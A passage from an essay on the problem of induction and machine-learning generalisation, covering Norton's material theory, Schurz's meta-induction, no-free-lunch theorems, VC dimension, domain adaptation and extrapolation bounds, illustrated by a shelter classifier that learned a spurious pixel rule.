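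Williams then applied the *proportional syllogism*, which says that if 95 percent of the Ms are P, and a is an M, then a has a 95 percent probability of being P. Our sample is one of the possible samples, so the proportion in the population is probably close to the proportion we observed in our sample. If a classifier labels 99 percent of 2,500 test photographs correctly, it probably labels at least 97 percent of the whole population correctly.

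Much depends on how the sample was obtained. Suppose the shelter will handle 100,000 photographs, 90,000 with a red pixel from its old camera and 10,000 with a yellow pixel from a new one. Suppose also that the animal rule is correct but the classifier has learned the pixel rule, so it is right about exactly 90 percent of the photographs. Nearly all possible samples of 2,500 contain roughly 250 yellow-pixel photographs, and the classifier's accuracy on them is close to 90 percent. But the shelter tested the classifier before the new camera arrived, so its sample has only red pixels and the classifier's accuracy on it is 100 percent. Fewer than one in 10^114 of the possible samples are like that, but the shelter could not have obtained any other kind. The fact that nearly all possible samples resemble the population does not help here, because the old camera could supply only a few of the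 possible samples.

Several critics have concluded that the argument works only for a random sample, meaning one that was as likely to be drawn as any other. Defenders reply that we need not *know* that our sample is random, as long as we have no reason to think that our procedure favours some members of the population over others. That reply may be fair when we are simply ignorant, but it does not cover the yellow-pixel photographs, because the shelter can see that they differ from everything in its sample and knows that the old camera could not have produced them.

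Norton (2025), in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, agrees with the critics. In his view, a particular fact justifies inferring from a sample to a population, namely that each individual had an equal chance of being selected. The shelter can make this true of its archive by drawing test photographs from it at random, but it can't do the same for photographs that don't exist yet.

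Even when a sample is perfectly random, the fact that samples usually match their populations does not establish that this population probably matches this sample. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, following Ian Hacking, treats this as the more serious fault. A procedure can be right in 95 percent of its uses and still probably be wrong in a particular case.

Suppose a bag holds 1,000 coins, of which 999 are fair and one lands heads 54 percent of the time. We pick a coin at random, toss it 2,500 times and get 1,325 heads, which is 53 percent. Over many draws and sets of tosses, the percentage of heads falls within two points of the coin's true rate about 95 percent of the time. If it does so here, we must be holding the biased coin, since 53 is within two points of 54 but not of 50. This result is about 55 times as likely with the biased coin as with a fair one, but there are 999 fair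 coins. The probability that we are holding the biased coin, and so that the sample is within two points of the true rate, is therefore 55/(55 + 999), or about 5 percent.

We could calculate the 5 percent only because we knew what was in the bag. In general, to get from a sample to a probability about its population, we need a *prior probability* for each possible population, assigned before we see the sample. Pierre-Simon Laplace treated all proportions as equally likely beforehand. On that assumption, after w successes in N trials, the probability of success on the next trial is (w + 1)/(N + 2). After a thousand red pixels in a thousand photographs, the probability that the next pixel is red is therefore 1,001/1,002. But the formula assumes that the next photograph comes from the same population as the others, which is the premise the shelter was trying to support. Most philosophers have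 also given up looking for an *a priori* argument for one particular prior.

### Norton's material theory

Norton's view that a sample supports a conclusion because of a fact about how someone took it is part of a general theory. He introduced the theory in 2003 with two inferences: some samples of bismuth melt at 271°C, so all do; and some samples of wax melt at 91°C, so all do. The inferences have the same form, but chemistry textbooks rely on the first kind, and the second is poor. They differ because bismuth is an element, and samples of an element are generally uniform in their physical properties, whereas "wax" names various mixtures of hydrocarbons.

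Norton concludes that there are no universal rules of induction. In his *material theory of induction*, facts about the particular subject license each inductive inference, and he calls these facts *material postulates*. He argues that we can't save a universal rule by limiting it to "uniform" kinds of thing. If we explain "uniform" by mentioning facts about elements and waxes, the rule is no longer universal. Otherwise, the word just means "the kinds for which this rule works".

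His favourite case is Marie Curie's work on radium. She inferred from one sample of radium chloride she had prepared that all radium chloride forms crystals of the same kind. A single instance is very weak support for a generalisation, but her inference was good because it relied on nineteenth-century discoveries about crystals. The most important was a principle named after the mineralogist René Just Haüy, that each crystalline substance generally has one characteristic form. Given that principle, one sample is enough and more would add little. The word "generally" is needed because some substances, such as calcium carbonate, crystallise in more than one form. Curie's conclusion could therefore have been false even though her evidence and the principle were both true, so her inference was an ordinary induction and not a demonstrative one.

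The theory rejects Hume's premise that every induction presupposes the same uniformity principle. Elliott Sober and Samir Okasha have argued that Hume made a logical error here. Even if every induction presupposes something, it does not follow that they all presuppose the same thing, just as everyone's having a mother does not mean that one woman is everyone's mother. If different inductions depend on different facts, we can use one to support another without arguing in a circle.

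The obvious objection is that this replaces circular justification with a regress. Haüy's principle is itself a generalisation about the world, so somebody had to learn it by induction, and that induction needed its own material postulate. Norton says in *The Material Theory of Induction* that audiences have often put this objection to him as a "Gotcha!" Skeels, in *A Tale of Two Nortons*, sets out a careful version due to Thomas Kelly. If we can learn a fact by induction only when we already know a second fact that licenses the induction, we must have learned the second fact with the help of a third, and so on. Because human knowledge is finite, the chain must either end in a postulate that nobody has justified or return to one it has already used.

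One could try to stop the regress by holding that a fact licenses an inference whether or not anybody knows it. Skeels shows that Norton takes this view in some passages of his 2003 article but in others holds that we must know the fact. Kelly replies that if the fact alone were enough, any inductive rule would be justified in a world that happened to suit it, and Hume's problem would trouble nobody. The view that the fact alone is enough is clearly too weak for a safety claim. An engineer who signs one needs grounds for believing the licensing fact, because without them she would be right only by luck.

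Norton's considered answer to the objection, given in *A material dissolution of the problem of induction* (2013), is that the apparent regress comes from an "unsustainable, hierarchical empiricism", on which each proposition can draw support only from propositions closer to observation. He thinks real sciences are more like an arch, in which the stones on each side hold up those on the other. For example, archaeologists use radiocarbon dating to check historians' dates for artefacts, and use historians' dates to calibrate radiocarbon dating.

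In the chapter on Hume in *The Large-Scale Structure of Inductive Inference*, Norton divides the objection into three versions. The first is that each postulate must be more general than the last, so the series never ends. Norton replies that support in a mature science runs in all directions, not steadily towards greater generality. The second is that induction could never begin, because at the start we have only particular facts and need general ones to license an inference. He replies that scientists adopt a hypothesis provisionally and must later find independent support for it, as masons hold up an unfinished arch with scaffolding. Astronomers in Ptolemy's tradition calculated the distances of the planets from the hypothesis that the heavenly spheres were packed together without gaps. Nobody ever found independent support for this hypothesis, and astronomers eventually abandoned both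 it and the distances. Copernicus's hypothesis also yielded distances, but Newton's mechanics later supported that hypothesis. The third version is that the postulates support each other in circles. Norton replies that a circle does harm only if it leads to a contradiction or leaves some question undetermined, and that scientists routinely repair both faults by revising a claim or collecting more evidence.

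This is a convincing description of how an established science holds together, but it is less convincing as an answer to Hume. The facts that support one another all come from past observation, so somebody who doubts that the past is a guide to the future will doubt them all at once, and their mutual support will not reassure them. Norton argues that two rival systems of science cannot coexist for long, because new evidence strengthens one and weakens the other until it collapses. That requires evidence that discriminates between the two systems, and no evidence available before t discriminates between "green" and "grue". Skeels concludes that neither version of the theory solves Hume's problem.

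Another objection is that some good inductions seem to have no licensing fact. *Does the Dome Defeat the Material Theory of Induction?* discusses an example by Richard Dawid. In Norton's Newtonian model, a tiny mass at the top of a specially shaped frictionless dome may stay there for any length of time and then slide off in any direction, and the model assigns no probabilities to these outcomes. Suppose that in each of 20,000 trials the mass sat still for exactly 16.8 seconds and then slid. Dawid thinks we could reasonably expect the same in the next trial, though no known fact about domes licenses that prediction.

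Norton's reply depends on whether the experimenters think their physics is complete. If they come to suspect that it is incomplete, they will look for a better theory, and that theory will justify the prediction. If they remain certain that it is complete, their record gives them no reason to expect anything. Similarly, a gambler who is certain that roulette spins are independent learns nothing from 20,000 blacks in a row. The article defends the material theory but argues that this reply is unsatisfactory, because the physics never made such a pattern unlikely and so the trials do not count against it.

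A neural network that has performed flawlessly in use, but whose workings nobody understands, is a more ordinary example of the same kind. Most people would place some trust in its record. On Norton's theory, they are entitled to do so only if they know some fact that connects the record with the next case, such as that the next case will arise under the same conditions. The theory also works best for mature sciences, and the study of trained networks is far younger than the chemistry of the elements.

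### Schurz's meta-induction

Hans Reichenbach accepted in 1938 that nobody can show an inductive conclusion to be true or even probable, but he thought we still have a reason to use induction. He compared us to a doctor who does not know whether an operation will save a patient, but knows that nothing else could. If the frequency of some event settles at a fixed value in the long run, someone who keeps adjusting their estimate to the observed frequency will eventually find that value. But many other rules would also find it eventually, and the argument puts no limit on how wrong the estimate may be in the meantime.

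Gerhard Schurz has developed a stronger argument of this type, using a theorem from machine learning. He applies induction to *methods* of prediction instead of to events, and calls this *meta-induction*. Suppose we have k methods, which may include a scientist, a neural network and an astrologer. In each round, every method predicts the next outcome with a number between 0 and 1, and we announce a weighted average of these numbers. Once we learn the outcome, we give each prediction a loss between 0 and 1, such as its distance from the outcome. A method whose losses so far add up to L has weight e^(−ηL), where η is a positive constant. With η = 0.136, a method whose total loss is 20 lower than another's has about 15 times its weight.

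If we fix the number of rounds n in advance and set η = √(8 ln k / n), then our average loss per round exceeds that of the best method by at most

√(ln k / 2n),

whatever the outcomes are. This excess is called *regret*. The proof follows W, the sum of all the weights. W starts at k, because each weight starts at 1. At the end it is at least as large as the weight of the best method, e^(−ηL\*), where L\* is that method's total loss. So ln W falls by at most ηL\* + ln k over the n rounds. An inequality due to Wassily Hoeffding implies that in each round ln W falls by at least η times our own loss in that round, minus η²/8. (This step requires that an average prediction never has a greater loss than the average of the separate losses, which is true of distance.) If our total loss is L, then

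ηL − nη²/8 ≤ ηL\* + ln k, so L − L\* ≤ (ln k)/η + nη/8.

The chosen value of η makes the two terms on the right equal, and they add up to √(n ln k / 2). Dividing by n gives the bound.

With 10 methods and 1,000 rounds, ln k is about 2.303 and the bound is √(2.303/2,000), or about 0.034. If the best of the ten methods has an average loss of 0.10, ours is at most 0.134. If we do not know the number of rounds in advance, we can change η as we go. The bound then holds after every round, but it is looser. It becomes 1.78√(ln k / n), which is about 0.085 in this example.

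The proof does not assume that nature is uniform, so the bound holds even if an adversary chooses each outcome to make our predictions wrong. Schurz therefore does not need to show that induction will succeed. He rejects Hume's last premise, that we are justified in an inference only if we have a chain of reasoning to its conclusion, and argues that it is reasonable to use a strategy that is optimal among the available ones. But the best available method may still be bad. If all ten methods do no better than a coin, with an average loss of 0.5, the theorem guarantees only that our average loss will not exceed 0.534.

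The theorem also requires us to learn the outcome after each prediction, since otherwise we cannot update the weights. It compares us only with the methods we have included. To be sure of including a perfect method for 1,000 photographs of cats and dogs, we could include every possible series of answers, which makes 2^1,000 methods. The bound would then be about 0.59, which is worse than the loss of 0.5 guaranteed by answering 0.5 every time. For the guarantee to be useful, someone must first choose a much smaller set of methods.

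Schurz uses the theorem to defend ordinary induction in two steps. First, the theorem establishes that meta-induction is optimal. Second, inductive methods have so far predicted much better than their rivals, so meta-induction now favours them. Tom Sterkenburg makes the main objection. He argues that the theorem supports meta-induction, which would stop favouring ordinary induction if ordinary induction began to fail. At most, the theorem supports following ordinary induction for the *next* prediction, and only if ordinary induction has so large a lead that the weighted average practically coincides with its prediction.

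### Meta-induction under distribution shift

In *Human Induction in Machine Learning*, Spelda and Stritecky apply Schurz's argument to learned systems. On their account, a model's test results support the inference that it will be about as accurate on further inputs. That inference is correct only if the environment where people use the model resembles the ones that supplied the training and test data, and people must infer this resemblance for themselves.

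Machine learning researchers have developed weaker and stronger versions of that human assumption. In *empirical risk minimisation*, the standard approach, training uses any pattern that reduces errors on the data, and people assume that all later inputs will come from the same distribution. In *invariant risk minimisation*, training uses data from several environments and is meant to keep only the patterns that hold in all of them. This would help against the pixel rule if one of the environments had yellow pixels, but otherwise the rule would hold in all of them. Spelda and Stritecky argue that both approaches depend on an induction from known environments to unknown ones, and that no one can justify this induction without circular reasoning.

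Spelda and Stritecky therefore propose claiming only that choosing a model is *optimal* given the record so far, not that the model will be *reliable* in a new environment. Developers would treat models and training methods as competing predictors, record how each performs in actual use, and weight them by their success. Spelda and Stritecky want public leaderboards for this, because the method works less well the more results companies keep private.

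Spelda and Stritecky acknowledge that this becomes difficult in two situations. In the first, the truth never becomes available. Astronomers use learned systems to reconstruct images of distant objects from the sparse signals of a few radio telescopes, and geoscientists use them to reconstruct past climates from traces in ice and tree rings. Researchers can't check these reconstructions directly, so they have to judge success on simulated data or on data from the here and now. In the second, an adversary keeps changing the inputs, so past success is a poor guide to future success. Spelda and Stritecky also consider results that arrive late, which may raise losses for a while. The long-run guarantee still holds if somebody eventually enters the results.

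Their claim that weighting by past success can only improve the choice of method is too strong. The bound allows up to 34 points of extra loss over 1,000 rounds with 10 methods, which could matter a great deal if each point is an accident. The theorem also concerns an average of predictions, while most organisations choose one model and deploy it. Choosing the model with the best record can go badly wrong. Suppose one model always answers "cat", another always answers "dog", and we always use whichever has made fewer mistakes. A hostile sender who knows this can work out our next answer and send the other animal. We are then wrong every time, although the better model is wrong at most half the time. Finally, the theorem assumes that every method predicts in every round, whereas records from actual use would often compare models that had worked in different places.

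### The first yellow-pixel photograph

Suppose the shelter's new camera has just taken its first photograph with a yellow pixel, and nobody has labelled it yet. The argument from large samples supports conclusions only about the population the shelter sampled. This photograph is not from that population, so the argument does not support any label for it.

Meta-induction gives an uninformative answer when the animal rule and the pixel rule are the two competing methods. They have made identical predictions on every red-pixel photograph, so they have equal weights. For a cat with a yellow pixel, the animal rule predicts 0 and the pixel rule predicts 1, so the weighted average is 0.5. The weights diverge only once photographs with yellow pixels are labelled, and such photographs are then no longer outside the data. With two methods and 1,000 rounds, η is about 0.074, and if the animal rule is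 correct, the pixel rule's share of the weight drops below 10 percent after 30 of these labelled photographs.

The material theory can justify an answer before there are any labels, if somebody finds the right fact. If a technician discovers that the coloured dot comes from a fault in each camera's sensor, the shelter has good reason to think that the dot is irrelevant to the correct label. If the photographs come from the archivist who marked her swapped captions in yellow, the shelter has equally good reason to think that the dot is relevant. Either fact concerns only the correct label, not which rule the network learned.

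## Theorems on what training data cannot settle

The training photographs did not determine the answer for the first yellow-pixel photograph, so some other fact had to. In the 1990s David Wolpert and others proved the *no-free-lunch theorems*, which extend this point to every possible learning method. *The No-Free-Lunch Theorems of Supervised Learning* (Sterkenburg and Grünwald, 2021) explains the idea with bowls of oatmeal.

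### Three days of oatmeal

On each of three mornings we get a bowl of oatmeal. Before tasting it we predict whether it will be tasty (T) or not (N), knowing only how the earlier bowls turned out. There are 2³ = 8 possible histories, from TTT to NNN. A prediction rule specifies a prediction for each of seven situations: before the first bowl, after T, after N, and after TT, TN, NT and NN. Each prediction can be T or N, so there are 2⁷ = 128 rules.

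The table shows how many errors two of them make. Both predict T on the first day. After that, "same again" predicts whatever happened the day before, and "change" predicts the opposite.

| History | Errors of "same again" | Errors of "change" |
|---|---|---|
| TTT | 0 | 2 |
| TTN | 1 | 1 |
| TNT | 2 | 0 |
| TNN | 1 | 1 |
| NTT | 2 | 2 |
| NTN | 3 | 1 |
| NNT | 2 | 2 |
| NNN | 1 | 3 |

Each of these two rules makes no errors in one history, one error in three histories, two errors in three and three errors in one. The same is true of the other 126 rules. To see why, take any rule and any pattern of successes and failures, such as right, wrong, right. The rule's first prediction was right, so we know what the first bowl was like. The first bowl determines the rule's second prediction, and since that prediction was wrong, we know the second bowl too. We can work out the third in the same way.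 Each of the eight patterns therefore occurs in exactly one history. One pattern contains no failures, three contain one, three contain two and one contains three, so every rule's error rate averages 1/2 over the eight histories.

The cats and dogs example works the same way. The training data fix the labels of red-pixel cats and red-pixel dogs, which leaves four ways to label the yellow-pixel ones: by the animal rule, by the pixel rule, "cat" for both, or "dog" for both. However a classifier labels the two kinds of yellow-pixel photograph, it is right about both under one of these labellings, about one under two of them, and about neither under the fourth. *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) gives the general count. With n possible inputs, k possible labels, and m inputs already seen, k^(n−m) labellings fit the data. At any unseen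 input, exactly k^(n−m−1) of them give each label.

### Whether all learning methods are equivalent

Wolpert took his results to mean that "all algorithms are equivalent, on average". One of his examples was *cross-validation*, which trains several methods on part of the data and keeps the one that does best on the rest. In his view it had no more formal justification than *anti-cross-validation*, which keeps the one that does worst.

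The words "on average" bring in an assumption, because this average gives every history the same weight, 1/8. With these weights, the probability of a third tasty bowl after two tasty ones is 1/8 divided by 2/8, which is 1/2, and it is also 1/2 after any other beginning. Weighting the histories equally therefore amounts to assuming that each bowl is an independent toss of a fair coin. Past tosses of a fair coin don't help anyone predict the next one, so all rules do equally well. Suppose instead that TTT and NNN have probability 3/8 each and the other six histories 1/24 each. Then "same again" averages 5/6 of an error over the three days, and "change" averages 13/6.

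Wolpert replied that for every set of weights that favours one method, another set favours its rival, and that anyone who uses a method must show that the real weights favour it. Sterkenburg and Grünwald answer that this only repeats the assumption one level up, since it now counts all sets of weights equally. They also see no reason to suppose that the universe assigns probabilities to whole learning problems. They think Wolpert has to justify the equal weights because he claims equivalence, and he has not done so. This seems right as a reply to Wolpert, but it does not help anyone who signs a safety claim, because they are making their own claim and need grounds for it even if not all methods are equivalent.

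A weaker result holds without assigning weights to the possible situations. For any method that uses only the data, there is a situation in which it does badly and some other method does well. For example, "same again" is wrong every day in the history NTN, which the rule "N first, then change" predicts perfectly.

In *Absolutely No Free Lunches!*, Belot (2020) proves stronger results of this kind for endless sequences of 0s and 1s. In his simplest case, a method succeeds on a sequence if, from some point on, it predicts every digit correctly. Any method succeeds on only countably many sequences, few enough to put in a numbered list, and fails on uncountably many. This is because the method and the digits up to its last error determine every later digit, and there are only countably many finite beginnings. Belot also proves that every method fails on some sequence where a rival succeeds.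 For some versions of the problem, he shows that every method has a strictly better rival, which succeeds on all the same sequences and on others too.

Ebtekar and colleagues show that the same counting argument applies if a company answers that its training method has generalised well on many earlier tasks. We can treat each task as a single input and its complete solution as the label. After any number of solved tasks, each possible solution to the next task appears in equally many of the remaining possibilities. They illustrate this with a toy model of evolution in which each creature computes one fixed function and dies when it gives a wrong answer. If the first generation contains every function in equal numbers, the creatures that survive the first three days do no better than chance on a new input on the fourth. This mathematical result resembles Hume's argument that past success cannot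 justify induction without circularity.

### Methods that take a model as well as data

Sterkenburg and Grünwald point out that these theorems are about *data-only* methods, which turn a set of data directly into a conclusion. Many standard methods are *model-dependent*. They need a second input, a *model*, which here means the set of rules that the user is willing to consider. (Elsewhere in machine learning, the word usually means a single trained system.)

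Empirical risk minimisation is model-dependent, because it picks the rule *in a given set* that makes the fewest errors on the data. Suppose the set contains K rules and the data are n independent draws from one distribution. The selected rule's expected error rate on further draws then exceeds that of the best rule in the set by at most

√(ln K / 2n).

With 1,000 rules and 10,000 examples, this is about 0.019, or 1.9 percentage points. The opposite method, which picks the rule with the *most* errors on the data, comes equally close to the worst rule in the set. So with a fixed set of rules and a reasonably large sample, we have good reason to prefer the first method to the second. A *model-relative justification* is a proof like this one, which shows that a method does well if the set of rules it is given suits the problem.

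The guarantee applies to whatever set of rules the user supplies. If the set contains only the animal rule and its reverse, which calls every cat a dog, one labelled red-pixel photograph is enough to select the animal rule. The same photograph selects the pixel rule if the set contains only that rule and its reverse. If the set contains both the animal rule and the pixel rule, they tie on every red-pixel photograph, and the method has to break the tie arbitrarily.

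In all three cases the selected rule is perfect on red-pixel photographs, which is all the guarantee covers. Sterkenburg and Grünwald say that the guarantee's assumption of an unchanged distribution can be relaxed only slightly. The rule's behavior on yellow-pixel photographs depends entirely on the choice of model.

Sterkenburg and Grünwald accept that somebody must still justify the model, and that doing so leads back to the general problem of induction. They also note that deep neural networks do not fit the scheme well, because their method and model are hard to separate. An engineer who uses a short list of candidate rules can defend that list, but nobody has written down an equivalent set of assumptions for a large network.

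### What learning theory proves about simplicity

Many people would defend the animal rule as simpler. In *Statistical Learning Theory and Occam's Razor*, Sterkenburg (2024) finds that learning theory supports a limited kind of preference for simplicity.

The theory measures how simple a set of rules is by its *Vapnik–Chervonenkis (VC) dimension*. A set of rules *shatters* a group of inputs if, for every way of labelling the group, some rule in the set produces those labels. The VC dimension is the size of the largest group that the set shatters. One example is the set of all rules of the form "dog if it weighs more than t kilograms, otherwise cat". We can choose t to give a single animal either label, but no t labels the lighter of two animals a dog and the heavier one a cat. The VC dimension is therefore 1, although the set contains infinitely many rules.

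A central theorem of the field states that some method can learn from a set of rules, whatever the distribution of the data, if and only if the set's VC dimension is finite. "Learn" means that with enough independent examples, the method will select, with probability at least 1 − δ, a rule whose error rate is within ε of the best in the set. If the VC dimension is d, the number of examples needed is, up to constant factors,

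(d + ln(1/δ)) / ε².

So a simpler set of rules needs fewer examples. Sterkenburg argues that anyone who wants such a guarantee has to express their prior assumptions as a simple set of rules, if they can do so honestly.

This gives no general reason to prefer a simple *rule*, because a complicated rule can belong to a simple set. An example from Ebtekar and colleagues uses arithmetic modulo 19, which keeps only the remainder after division by 19. An unknown function gives 4 for the input 4, 8 for 8 and 11 for 11, and we want its value at 0. The function x fits and gives 0. The function x³ − 4x² − 6x + 9 also fits, and gives 9. The first belongs to the set of functions a₁x + a₀, and the second to the set x³ − 4x² + a₁x + a₀. Each set has 19² = 361 members. The guarantee is equally strong for either set if we choose it beforehand, even though the second looks contrived to suit the data.

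A small set protects against *overfitting*, which is selecting a rule that matches accidents of the sample, but not against *underfitting*, which happens when the set contains no good rule. Sterkenburg splits the selected rule's error rate into the error rate of the best rule in the set and the excess over it. The theorem limits only the excess. In the cats and dogs case, the set containing the animal rule and its reverse has VC dimension 1, and so does the set containing the pixel rule and its reverse. Learning theory therefore treats the two sets as equally simple and gives no reason to start with one rather than the other.

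Kevin Kelly objects that people act on predictions, and that their actions can change the distribution the data came from. Sterkenburg accepts this as a limit on what the theory covers.

### Training in one place and working in another

*Domain adaptation* is the problem of learning from one distribution for use on another. The learner has labelled examples from the old conditions and unlabelled ones from the new. The shelter would be in this position if it had thousands of photographs from its new camera but nobody had marked which ones showed cats.

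Ben-David, Lu and colleagues (2010), in *Impossibility Theorems for Domain Adaptation*, studied three assumptions that might make such learning possible:

1. The unlabelled inputs have similar distributions in the two places, as far as the learner's set of rules can distinguish them.
2. Some single rule in the set has a low error rate in both places.
3. The probability of each label for a given input is the same in both places (*covariate shift*).

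They proved that if we drop either of the first two assumptions, the remaining ones do not guarantee success for any learning method that receives no labels from the new conditions.

The cats and dogs example shows why both are needed. Suppose the old photographs all have red pixels, the new ones all have yellow pixels, and half of each group shows cats. The correct label for each photograph is fixed, so covariate shift holds. Suppose also that the set contains the animal rule and the pixel rule. One of them is correct everywhere, so the second assumption holds. But the two rules agree on every old photograph and disagree on every new one, so the first assumption fails. The unlabelled yellow-pixel photographs look the same whichever rule is correct, so the learner has no way to determine which to use.

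Now let the set contain only the animal rule and its reverse. Neither rule uses the pixel, so the old and new photographs have identical distributions as far as these rules can distinguish them, and the first assumption holds. But if the pixel rule is correct, the animal rule is always right on the old photographs and always wrong on the new ones, and its reverse does the opposite, so no rule in the set works on both. The learner will choose the animal rule and fail on the new photographs, and it cannot detect this failure from the data.

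Unlabelled photographs can therefore help to check the first assumption but not the second, which depends on the missing labels. Ben-David and Urner show in *On the Hardness of Domain Adaptation* that even under very strong assumptions about how the two distributions are related, the total number of examples needed can grow without limit as the number of possible inputs grows. In some settings, most of these can be unlabelled examples from the new conditions, which are often much cheaper to collect.

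### Two processes that nearly agree on the training data

The animal and pixel rules agree exactly on the training data. More often, two hypotheses differ slightly there and greatly elsewhere, so whether we can tell them apart depends on how much data we have. In *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?*, Aguilar, Hoelscher and colleagues (2026) calculate how much is needed.

They consider two processes that turn an input x into a number. Within the *training window*, the region that the training inputs come from, the two outputs differ by at most e. (To be exact, e limits the root-mean-square difference: square the differences, average them over the training distribution and take the square root.) One of the processes generates n measurements, each with independent, normally distributed noise of standard deviation s. A test is any procedure that looks at these measurements and names one of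 the two processes. Aguilar and colleagues prove that no test can be right about both processes with a probability above

Φ(√n · e / 2s),

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z.

The proof treats the n measurements as one point in n-dimensional space. Without noise, the point would lie at one position under the first process and at another under the second. Let D be the distance between these positions, so that D² is the sum of the squared differences at the n inputs. The best test picks the process whose position is nearer. It fails only if the noise moves the point more than D/2 towards the wrong position, so it succeeds with probability Φ(D/2s). On average D² is at most n·e². Because Φ(D/2s) is a concave function of D², variation in D from sample to sample can only reduce the average success rate, and the bound follows.

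Suppose e = 0.01 and s = 0.2. With 100 measurements, √n · e / 2s is 10 × 0.01 / 0.4 = 0.25, and the bound is about 60 percent, compared with 50 percent for a coin toss. With 10,000 measurements, the value is 2.5 and the bound is about 99 percent. If the two processes differ by exactly 0.01 at every input, the best test reaches these bounds. Cross-validation and tests on held-out data cannot do better, since they use the same measurements.

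So this theorem limits what we can learn from few or noisy data, but it hardly limits us once √n · e is much larger than s. How large n must be depends on e, which can be very small even for processes that diverge widely later. Aguilar and colleagues compare the sine function with a degree 9 polynomial that approximates it. The two differ by about 0.0016 between −π and π, and by about 230 between π and 3π. With s = 0.2, the bound reaches 99 percent only at roughly 340,000 measurements. Both functions are smooth and easy to write down, so assuming that the true process is smooth would not help us choose between them.

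Even if we collect that many measurements and reject the polynomial, other candidates remain. For any nonzero constant c, there is a process that equals the sine up to x = π and adds c(x − π) to it from there on. All of these processes agree exactly with the sine on the training window, so e = 0 and the bound is Φ(0), or 50 percent, for every n. The animal and pixel rules also have e = 0, which is why more red-pixel photographs never help to choose between them.

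A few measurements just outside the window can distinguish two processes that no number of measurements inside it could tell apart. For example, the sine and the version that adds (x − π) differ by 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1 at those same distances beyond π. With one measurement at each of these four points, and again with s = 0.2, D is √1.875, or about 1.37, and the best test is right with probability Φ(3.42), more than 99.9 percent. More generally, Aguilar and colleagues show that if the difference between two processes grows by at least r per unit of distance from the edge of the window, an evenly sampled strip of width √3 · e/r is wide enough for the difference there to be at least e.

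This helps only with candidates that begin to diverge near the edge. If the extra term starts at 2π instead of π, the four measurements don't detect it. The growth rate r is therefore a background premise. Extending the window also creates a new edge, and there are always processes that match the sine up to that edge and diverge beyond it.

### Entailment and credibility

All these theorems describe cases where at least two hypotheses fit the same data, exactly or nearly, but disagree about inputs outside the data. They prove that the data alone do not determine how the pattern continues.

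These theorems do not show that all continuations are equally credible. Wolpert's equivalence depends on equal weights, which are themselves an assumption. Belot's theorems need no weights, but their claim that failures are far more common than successes rests on comparing the sizes of infinite sets. The size of a set does not determine how likely we are to encounter one of its members.

The bound from Aguilar and colleagues also allows one rule to be more credible than the other, because it applies to whichever of the two cases a test handles worse. A test that ignores the photographs and always answers "animal rule" is always right if the animal rule is correct and always wrong if the pixel rule is, so it scores zero by the theorem's standard. But if we have good grounds for being 99 percent confident in the animal rule, this answer has a 99 percent chance of being right.

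Ebtekar and colleagues propose a general way to assign unequal credibility. They build on *Solomonoff induction*, which predicts with a weighted mixture of all possible computer programs and gives shorter programs more weight. A program's length depends on the programming language, so they measure it relative to an *information vantage point*, which is everything the predictor already has access to. For someone who knows about animals and cameras, the animal rule probably takes fewer words to specify than the pixel rule. For the archivist who swapped the captions, "the caption I gave it" may be even shorter.

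They prove that another method can predict better than theirs only to the extent that its code contains extra information about the data. No computer can carry out the full procedure, so it serves as an ideal for practical methods to approximate. Like Schurz's theorem about meta-induction, the guarantee only compares methods of prediction with one another, and does not show that the shortest program that fits the red-pixel photographs will be right about the yellow ones.

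## Theorems that guarantee extrapolation under an assumption

Several theorems guarantee that a learned rule will do well on new inputs if a premise about the new conditions or the correct rule is true. Using any of them in practice requires knowing what evidence could test its premise.

### New proportions of familiar inputs

Suppose 2 percent of the shelter's training photographs show animals at night, but 20 percent of the photographs in use will, making night scenes ten times as common in use as in training. Aaronson and colleagues prove a guarantee for cases like this. Let ε be the error rate we are willing to accept. If no set of inputs with probability at least ε in use is more than ten times as likely in use as in training, then about ten times the usual amount of training data is enough to achieve that error rate.

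To see why, let ε be 1 percent. If the inputs that a rule gets wrong have a probability of at least 1 percent in use, then by the premise they have a probability of at least 0.1 percent in training, so enough training data will expose the rule. Suppose we have a list of 1,000 rules, one of which is correct. A rule that is wrong on at least 0.1 percent of training inputs fits n independent examples with probability at most 0.999ⁿ, which is less than e^(−0.001n). The probability that any bad rule on the list fits them all is therefore less than 1,000 · e^(−0.001n), which falls below 5 percent at about 9,900 examples. If conditions were the same in use as in training, about 990 examples would be enough.

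If a sizeable set of inputs never occurred in training, no amount of data is enough, because the formula for the number of examples then divides by zero. The guarantee therefore doesn't cover the yellow-pixel photographs, and Aaronson and colleagues concede that it doesn't cover most of the cases people care about in practice. It still holds when a few inputs are new. If half a percent of the inputs in use are new and the rest keep their proportions, then new inputs make up at most half of any set with a probability of 1 percent, and about twice the usual data are enough. The selected rule could be wrong about every new input and still stay within the 1 percent error limit.

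The premise about proportions concerns only inputs, so the shelter can partly check it with unlabelled photographs, for example by counting night scenes. But the premise covers every sizeable set of inputs, including sets that nobody thought to count. Comparing whole distributions is rarely feasible. Klivans, Stavropoulos and Vasilyan (2023), in *Testable Learning with Distribution Shift*, point out that even in simple cases the number of samples needed grows exponentially with the number of measurements that describe each input. The guarantee also assumes that one rule on the list is correct both in training and in use, and the shelter cannot confirm this with unlabelled photographs.

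### Rules that use few features

Aaronson and colleagues' main theorem allows inputs that never occurred in training, provided that what is new about them does not matter. They describe each input by n features and consider rules that depend on at most k of them, which they call *k-sparse*. They assume that the correct rule is k-sparse. Let d be the VC dimension of the available rules on any fixed choice of k features. The theorem requires

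Õ((d + k log n) / ε)

independent training examples, where the tilde means that the formula leaves out a logarithmic factor. With high probability, every k-sparse rule that fits all these examples then has an error rate of at most ε in any new conditions that meet one requirement. The features used by the learned rule and those used by the correct rule must, taken together, have the same joint distribution as in training. All the other features can change in any way.

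The proof is short. Whether the two rules disagree about an input depends only on the features that at least one of them uses. Those features have the same distribution in training and in the new conditions, so the rules disagree equally often in both. The usual theorem for unchanged conditions limits how often they disagree in training, so the same limit applies in the new conditions.

The term k log n accounts for the extra examples needed because we don't know in advance which features matter, and it is small. Suppose the features are yes-or-no questions, and we allow any rule that uses three of them. For an error rate of at most 1 percent with 95 percent confidence, about 2,750 examples are enough with a thousand features and about 4,820 with a million, by a counting argument like the one for the 1,000 rules.

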